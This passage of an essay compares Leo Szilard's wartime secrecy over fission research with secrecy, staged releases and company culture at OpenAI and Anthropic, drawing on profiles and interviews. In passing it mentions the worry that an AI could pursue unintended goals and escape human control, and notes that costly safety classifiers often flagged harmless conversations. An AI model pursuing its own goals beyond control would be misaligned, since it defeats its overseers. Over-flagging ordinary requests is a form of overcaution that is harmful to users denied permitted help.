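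Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940, when he started with his own work. In February he finished a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. His biographer Lanouette told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Einstein then let the White House know that Szilard would publish unless the promised money arrived, and "in effect they blackmailed the government." In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to withhold it, partly by hinting at an official policy that did not exist. In April an admiral who sat in on the Briggs committee had told the physicists that they could censor themselves if they liked.

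In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, without realizing its relevance to bombs. Other physicists, some as far away as Britain, protested. As France was collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found journal editors willing to send him uranium papers before printing them. His committee of physicists passed the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within weeks this arrangement covered all American research on fission, and the government had no part in it.

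### What the secret about graphite was worth

The most famous result the physicists withheld was a measurement of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that uranium nuclei catch them more easily. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to get than heavy water, but it would work only if carbon absorbed very few neutrons. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon did absorb very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and by Szilard's account Fermi "really lost his temper". George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side.

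Walther Bothe's test in Heidelberg in January 1941 gave the bad result that turned the Germans towards heavy water, so Szilard's secret may have kept Germany from building a reactor. Weart thought in 1976 that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed."

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes that much harder to believe. Park and his colleagues recalculated the results in the wartime reports with modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, which express how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron. Lower is better for a reactor, and a German theorist had calculated that anything up to 7.8 might work.

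| Source of the figure | Absorption by pure carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Fermi and Anderson, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Fermi's number was less of a triumph than it looks, and Bothe's less of a blunder. Fermi was almost certainly right by accident, because errors in his method cancelled the effect of impurities, and a repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9. Everyone was also using a figure for how carbon scatters neutrons that was nearly a fifth too low. Bothe's graphite was poor. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 for the best American graphite, which went into the Chicago reactor.

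Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, detected the boron in the graphite a few months after Bothe's test. The German Army knew about it when it ruled out graphite in February 1942, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Graphite comes from coke, and Germany was so short of coke that Hitler told his advisers the shortage could lose Germany the war. The Americans had also been close to giving up on graphite until they found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.

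If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number would have helped Germany only a little. Bothe might have realized from it that his sample was at fault, and the Germans might have started looking for better carbon a year earlier, but they would still have had to make that carbon without American oil. Some of the secret was also already in print. Soviet physicists published good results on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, as Ord points out, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Ord's dates also suggest that withholding Turner's paper gained very little against Germany, where physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940. It may have gained more against the Soviet Union, which learned about plutonium from its spies in 1943.

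Secrecy inside Germany may have contributed to Bothe's error. The Army circulated research reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's work on boron. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had, and had used a better scattering figure available to him, he would have got 5.0, almost the same as the Manhattan Project's value.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) because people worried about AI were citing Szilard as someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and successfully reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. She found that the patent, which Amodei mentioned as part of what he admired, achieved nothing,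 either as a way to keep the idea secret or as a way to interest the military. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein said that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and mainly wanted the British to pay attention.

### From silence to compartments

Wellerstein thinks the campaign was still the most important thing Szilard did, because it got physicists used to security review, which continued after its original purpose was gone. Between 1939 and 1943, responsibility for secrecy passed from individual physicists to the journals, then to a civilian agency in Washington and finally to the Army. The people who set up the early arrangements expected them to be temporary. Even the military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

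Szilard had wanted to keep results from Germany while trusted laboratories went on sharing them. Under Groves, the Army also compartmentalised the project, giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. The women watching dials at Oak Ridge therefore did not know they were separating uranium. Los Alamos was partly an exception, because Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that scientists there had to be able to discuss the whole problem. They did so at a weekly colloquium, behind a guarded fence.

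Szilard then suffered under the system he had helped start, when the Army held up his petition and later classified it. According to Weart, Szilard and Teller became strong advocates of open publication.

Secrecy also gave Soviet scientists clues, including the silence in American journals and a sentence cut from the Smyth Report. Groves released this official account three days after Nagasaki so that scientists would know what they could and could not discuss. The first version mentioned a problem that can shut a reactor down, and officials removed that sentence from the second. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

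### OpenAI and the GPT-2 release

At OpenAI, employees were used to publishing freely, keeping their code in one shared repository and talking in company-wide Slack channels. In 2018 Amodei, then in charge of safety, started pressing for research to be reviewed before publication for information hazards, which are risks that come from true information becoming widely known. He worried, for instance, that a paper might alert China to a major advance. This account comes from *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a 2026 profile based partly on interviews with seven people who worked with him there. It also reports that he wrote memos on an offline computer and gave colleagues printed copies because he did not want to share them online. His safety team, and later the team that built GPT-3, kept many of their code repositories and Slack channels private.

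The review he proposed was much like Breit's committee, with researchers checking one another's papers for clues that might help a foreign power. The private channels were closer to Groves's compartmentalisation, because they shut out people who worked for the same organisation.

Colleagues shut out of the private channels resented them, and they resented the safety team's caution too. In 2019 the team held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for several months over concerns that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might turn out to be AGI. "The safety team felt like a priesthood," a former OpenAI leader said. The profile's sources are mostly anonymous and may have reasons to dislike Amodei, whose company is now OpenAI's chief rival. But two people described the private channels, whose existence is a matter of fact rather than opinion, and it is easy to believe that people excluded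 from them stopped trusting the members. Within about two years Amodei and his closest allies had left OpenAI.

The public saw one result of this caution in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the complete model in November. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on the launch, and they discuss it in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic published. One of them remembers sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. Amodei replied with something like "Yes." Another calls the launch a "slightly strange, safety-oriented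 thing" that they did together before doing a much larger one, meaning Anthropic.

Whereas Szilard had tried to hide his finding, OpenAI announced its own to the world's press, described the method in a paper and held back the finished product. Ord thinks one of the most valuable secrets about the bomb was that it could work, because governments hesitate to spend heavily on something that might fail. OpenAI gave away the equivalent secret on the first day. By August two computer scientists from Brown University had built and released a model of the same size. As a way of keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, the staged release therefore worked for about six months. It was more useful as practice, since GPT-2 was too weak to do great harm and the people involved learned what withholding a model was like before they had one as dangerous as Mythos.

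### Closed doors and open channels at Anthropic

Security at Anthropic may remind a visitor of Los Alamos. In *What Is Claude?*, an article for The New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus describes a San Francisco headquarters with no sign outside and guards who intercept anyone who takes a wrong turn. Outsiders may enter only two of the company's ten floors, and an employee escorted him to the bathroom. Anthropic allows its staff almost no branded clothing, and a notice at the exit reminds them to hide their badges. He thinks the precautions are probably justified, because people sometimes wait outside with telephoto lenses. Access to the models is restricted even more tightly than access to the building.

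Amodei told Patel in 2023 that Anthropic had put a "two key system" on access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and kept other safeguards secret from adversaries. He admitted that these measures together would not stop a determined government. When Patel asked at what point he would be "Los Alamos-ing it", Amodei recalled a running joke about building AGI in a data centre next to a nuclear power plant next to a bunker, with everybody living in the bunker. He thought something like that might happen, though perhaps "not something quite as cartoonish."

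Inside Anthropic, people describe something close to the reverse of compartmentalisation. At twice-monthly meetings that employees call "Dario's Vision Quests", Amodei brings up a sprawling document and gives his frank views on AI, politics and war. A person close to him told the profile's reporters that anyone can argue with him on Slack and he will respond "in good faith as a peer." Albergotti (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that Amodei has talked openly on Slack since the company was small, and has trusted employees to keep what he says to themselves.

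Oppenheimer's colloquium worked similarly, since people could talk freely once the guards had let them in. But the Army could read the mail at Los Alamos, while Anthropic relies on the goodwill of more than 3,000 people. In early March 2026, days after the Pentagon's deadline passed, The Information obtained a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and complained that he had not given President Trump "dictator-style" praise. According to Albergotti, the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and the memo encouraged officials to carry out their threat against the company. Amodei apologised the next day and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views." Joliot-Curie had shown in 1939 that one uncooperative person can end a secret, and a chief executive takes that risk whenever he tells thousands of employees what he thinks of the president.

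The founders know this part of the history. In *Building Anthropic*, one of them says there are two ways to be conservative about a new technology. A person can take its possible harms seriously, or think it arrogant to believe the idea will work at all. He says the arguments between Fermi and Szilard in 1939 were exactly like this. Szilard himself drew nearly the same distinction. The founder uses it to explain why AI researchers were slow to worry, but he doesn't mention secrecy. Soon afterward, his colleagues praise their own "constant publishing" of safety research, which they believe has helped change people's minds.

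Much of Anthropic's secrecy would exist even if nobody there had heard of Szilard, because competitors want to copy its models and any company in that position would protect them. Amodei's secrecy at OpenAI in 2018 is better evidence of the physicists' influence, because OpenAI had almost nothing to sell then and the secrecy annoyed his colleagues.

### What outsiders cannot see

Amodei has noticed that secrecy conflicts with his race to the top, which works only if companies can see one another's good work. He told Patel that labs had used safety research to compete for recruits, but that this is harder with security because "a bunch of the stuff you have to do quietly." Outsiders learn how good a lab's security is mainly when it fails. He hoped people would come to treat a leak as a reason not to work somewhere.

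Secrecy can make a lab's mistakes harder to correct. In 1941 an American graphite expert told Szilard that very little boron could escape when a sample burned, and Bothe reasoned the same way in Germany. Both were wrong. Szilard and Hanle each suspected this, but they were on opposite sides of the war and could not compare notes. A mistake in an AI company's unpublished safety test could go uncorrected for just as long, even without a war, if only that company's staff see the test.

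Rivals also have to guess about any model a lab keeps for its own use, much as Compton guessed about Heisenberg. Bohr wanted openness between countries to prevent this kind of suspicion.

An AI lab has an easier choice than Szilard had. Fermi's measurement of carbon was itself a step towards the bomb, so Szilard could not let people check it without helping them build a reactor. A lab can guard its models' weights and still publish what the models can do, how it tested them and what went wrong.

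## Whether the reading shaped the culture

Amodei himself credited the book for his habit of writing guarded memos at OpenAI, but he is one person. The claim that histories of the bomb changed what Anthropic's staff believe and how the company behaves is much larger. People who already feared AI may have chosen Rhodes's history because it matched their fears. Or employees may use the book mostly to show colleagues and reporters that they belong and take the danger seriously.

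These explanations make different predictions about when people read the book, who they are, and what happens when safety costs the company money.

| | The book changed people | Worried people chose the book | The book is a badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | People read it, and their beliefs or habits change afterwards | The beliefs come first, often by years | Reading spreads once people learn that the boss likes it |
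| Readers | Some start out unworried, and they end up different from similar colleagues who haven't read it | Mostly physicists and people who already fear AI | Mostly newcomers and people who talk to the press, some of whom never finish it |
| Costly decisions | People bring up the bomb when they argue for them | People make them, and would have done so without the book | People mention the book in interviews but not when money is at stake |

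The reading could have played different roles for different people at the same lab. A founder might have changed his habits after reading Rhodes, a researcher hired in 2021 might have read the book before joining, and someone hired in 2026 might have bought a copy to fit in.

### The culture to be explained

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time working on Anthropic's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). Twice a month he gives the company an hour-long talk, known as "Dario Vision Quest", for which he brings three or four pages of notes. He wants employees to feel that the mission is sincere and to have "faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason".

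Dario Amodei's sense of historic purpose seems to strengthen the culture at Anthropic. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that, according to former employees, it makes staff more loyal. One said that people there saw a "once-in-a-civilization opportunity". A major investor said, "He's more of a religious leader than he is a CEO." The remark may have been a complaint, since other investors grumble that Amodei ignores their advice, but it also describes his job fairly. He leaves pay, reorganisations and most of the company's structure to others, chiefly his sister, and leads through essays and messages.

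The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic for a November report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes. The Post found that people inside the company treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Staff call themselves Ants. By 2022 the company was giving recruits a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager described it to one unsuccessful candidate as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

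A company that screens recruits for their outlook will hire people with similar outlooks, whatever they have read. Amodei's talks then reinforce that outlook. An employee who attends them all hears him for about 26 hours a year. Reading Rhodes's 886 pages would take about 30 hours at two minutes a page, and a hundred copies would have reached only a small share of the staff. An employee who talks about the historic importance of AI therefore more likely got the idea from Amodei than from Rhodes. The book could still have influenced the company indirectly if it influenced Amodei.

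### Which came first

Amodei worried about technology and war long before he co-founded Anthropic. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that in high school he studied utilitarian philosophy and worried about the millennium bug. In 2003, as a second-year student at the California Institute of Technology, he wrote in the student newspaper that his classmates were ignoring the coming invasion of Iraq. He urged them to protest and warned them against becoming technicians without morals who ran the machinery of war as casually as they did calculations.

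That sounds like someone who had been reading about Los Alamos, and Amodei may have been. Rhodes's history had been out for seventeen years, and he was the sort of student who would read it, but nobody seems to have reported when he first did. The article therefore shows that his concern about scientists and weapons predates OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether he had it before he knew the book.

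His fear of AI also came early. In November 2017 he told an audience of national security specialists in Washington that new AI systems might act too fast for people "to supervise, give the go-ahead to, or maybe even understand." In a 2022 internal memo that later surfaced in court records, he wrote that capable AI "seems more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons." He wrote this a year before Roose noticed that the book was popular with the company's staff.

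The readers who can be identified seem to have chosen the book because it was about people like them. In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, someone who works on AI governance suggests that Rhodes appeals to AI developers because much of the book is about doing science and engineering and thinking about the consequences. Barak read it before he joined OpenAI, so it could have influenced him, but he has not said that it led him there.

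Rhodes's visit to the book club in late 2025 was a small, accidental test of whether its members took their beliefs from him. He told them that people say every new technology will destroy the world, so if they did, some of them should have become less worried. There are no reports that any did, and the following July more than 500 Anthropic employees signed the letter about pacing AI. This is thin evidence, because no reporter seems to have asked the club's members. Still, they had just read 900 pages by Rhodes, and his disagreement apparently didn't change their views.

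The idea that the book is a badge has limited support. It would explain why the book keeps coming up in interviews, and a chief executive's known favourite is a natural choice for a company book club. But a badge is meant to be seen, and the club met without an audience. Hardly any employees mentioned nuclear physics when they could comment publicly under the July letter.

### Other sources of the same beliefs

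Effective altruism explains more than the history of the bomb does about who joined Anthropic in its first years, since many early hires belonged to the movement. Early investors from the movement included Sam Bankman-Fried, later imprisoned for fraud, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Money also came from outside it, including from Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The movement may also have influenced what staff do with their wealth. The British journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2026) reports in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares and employees 50 percent, with the company adding matching contributions. These pledges have no parallel at Los Alamos, but giving away a large part of one's income is standard practice among effective altruists.

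But the movement doesn't explain the ambition. Some early employees had expected a company of "armchair philosophers" and were surprised to find colleagues who badly wanted to build superintelligent models. A person who worked closely with Amodei said he "doesn't map neatly" onto such labels.

Older writing about existential risk explains what lab staff fear better than any history could. In the 2022 memo, Amodei put the chance that AGI would lead to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent. Twenty years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined existential risk in almost the same terms, as something that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Amodei has also known Nate Soares, who has spent years arguing that AI will kill everyone, for over a decade. The central worry in this literature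 is that an AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Rhodes's history can teach a reader how governments and scientists handle a terrible weapon, but not the idea of a machine that escapes human control, because no one in it fears that the bomb will have goals of its own.

Science fiction may also have shaped the culture. Boris Cherny credited it with showing him the danger, and Amodei's January 2026 essay opens with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*, as the investment site LongPort notes. But like physics, science fiction is a weak explanation of Anthropic in particular, because programmers all over the industry grew up on the same novels and most of them work at companies without a culture like Anthropic's.

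The quarrel with OpenAI best explains why this group became so close. Someone who often talked to the founders at the time recalled "grown adults saying, 'This guy will bring the end of the world,'" about Sam Altman, and called it "an incredibly productive rallying cry." The founders had an opponent and a mission before they had a product. Amodei's distrust of Altman has lasted so long that some employees joke that he has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's username. When reporters asked people close to Anthropic about influences on Amodei, few could name any beyond his sister, the other founders and his wife, Camilla Clark. They were presumably thinking of people rather than books, but more of them would probably have mentioned Szilard if Amodei were widely known to be guided by him.

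Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that holding back the first version of Claude for about six months had commercial costs but "set the culture of the company". On this account, employees learned what the company valued by watching it accept those costs. That is plausible, since people tend to believe a boss who has just lost money over a principle.

Money explains little about the founders' motives but a good deal about employees' motives in 2026. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) repeats an Axios report, based on a single source, that Amodei worries about new hires who come for the pay and not the mission. The word "rats" is the headline writer's, not Amodei's. He has reason to worry. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. By d'Ancona's figures, the company's 5,300 employees were worth $59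 million each on average at the first traded price. About 600 of them, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million, so a typical employee had less than the average. Still, someone with a fraction of that sum tied up in company shares has a strong reason to stay, even without a sense of destiny. The people who left OpenAI in 2020 could not have counted on anything like that much money.

### Costly decisions and the reasons for them

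No current or former employee of Anthropic appears to have publicly attributed any of the company's decisions to the history of the bomb. Such a statement would be the clearest sign that the book had changed the company. The one such statement about a decision at OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to be Amodei's remark about his OpenAI memos, and that decision was only about who could read a document.

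There are other reasons for all the expensive decisions, including the Pentagon dispute and the withholding of Mythos. In 2025 researchers feared that the Claude 4 models could help people make biological weapons, so the company built classifiers, filters that flag conversations on the subject. These were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. When the finance team complained that they were reducing profit margins, Amodei insisted on keeping them for safety, according to one person's account in The Information's profile, but there is no report that he mentioned Hiroshima.

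People rarely cite a book when they argue about margins, so the lack of citations does not prove that the reading had no effect. A person can become readier to believe that a technology is dangerous after reading a history, and years later give only the danger as a reason for caution. But this influence is nearly impossible to distinguish from a temperament the reader already had. The claim that Rhodes changed how Anthropic works would need an example, and so far the only one comes from a different company.

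### Destiny as flattery

Some critics think the atmosphere of historic purpose flatters the people in it. D'Ancona, writing just after the stock market listing, first credits Anthropic with its stand against the Pentagon, its decision to withhold Mythos, and donations that could reach $390 billion, including the company's own contributions. But he calls the company's story a parable of "hubris presenting itself as morality", and of brilliant but feckless young people with colossal power over everyone else's fate.

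A former employee told The Washington Post that people at Anthropic "put on our capes" and set out to be the responsible ones, then reason that because they are responsible, "it's responsible to acquire more power". The investor Bill Gurley, who has no stake in the company, made the same point more crudely, saying that with a virtuous mission "you can rationalize all types of behaviors."

The history of the bomb is useful to anyone who reasons like this. It lets the staff of a software company see themselves as heirs of Szilard and Oppenheimer, in a story where the physicists do build the bomb. The history also includes facts that should make the comparison less flattering, such as that Germany had no bomb and that the scientists' petition never reached the president. A reader who wants to feel important can accept the comparison and ignore those facts.

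Amodei's defenders answer that people who only wanted to feel important would not keep making sacrifices. Brad Carson calls him "extremely principled", but Carson runs a political group that Anthropic funds. The classifiers are better evidence than the more famous cases, because they brought customers no visible benefit and the company no praise. The Pentagon dispute cost a great deal, but d'Ancona points out that it also sent Claude to the top of the app rankings as people cancelled ChatGPT. The donation pledges would cost the founders a huge amount if they keep them. However, Huxiu reports that the prospectus describes the 80 percent pledge as revocable, and on d'Ancona's figures the average founder would still have more than $5 billion left.

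The 2022 memo is also good evidence of sincerity. In it, Amodei told his staff that the chance of humanity's destruction or permanent stunting was 20 to 30 percent. The next year he told the public that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong was 10 to 25 percent. The private number was higher, even though it covered a narrower kind of disaster. Someone inventing a danger to sell a product would surely have given the public the higher number. This counts against the science writer Philip Ball's suggestion, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry has imposed the story of machines destroying humanity. Fear does not seem to please investors either. A fund manager who had met with Anthropic wished that Amodei would "stop scaring everyone".

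So the charge that it is all marketing looks weak. D'Ancona makes a different charge, which the costly choices do not refute. He objects to "the recklessness of those who believe absolutely in their own rectitude". Such people are sincere and will give up money for their principles, which may make them more dangerous. Soares made a similar point more mildly when he remarked that it takes a certain kind of person to take the arguments about extinction seriously and still start an AI company.

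Evidence that Anthropic chose to give up some of its lead would answer d'Ancona better, but that evidence is mixed. Delaying the first Claude was probably such a choice. But the company also took money from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, after Amodei wrote to staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. In early 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

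On the morning of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace how it trains and releases its models, and would take "as long as is necessary" to be sure of their safety. He and the other six founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, so other shareholders cannot outvote them on whether to slow down.
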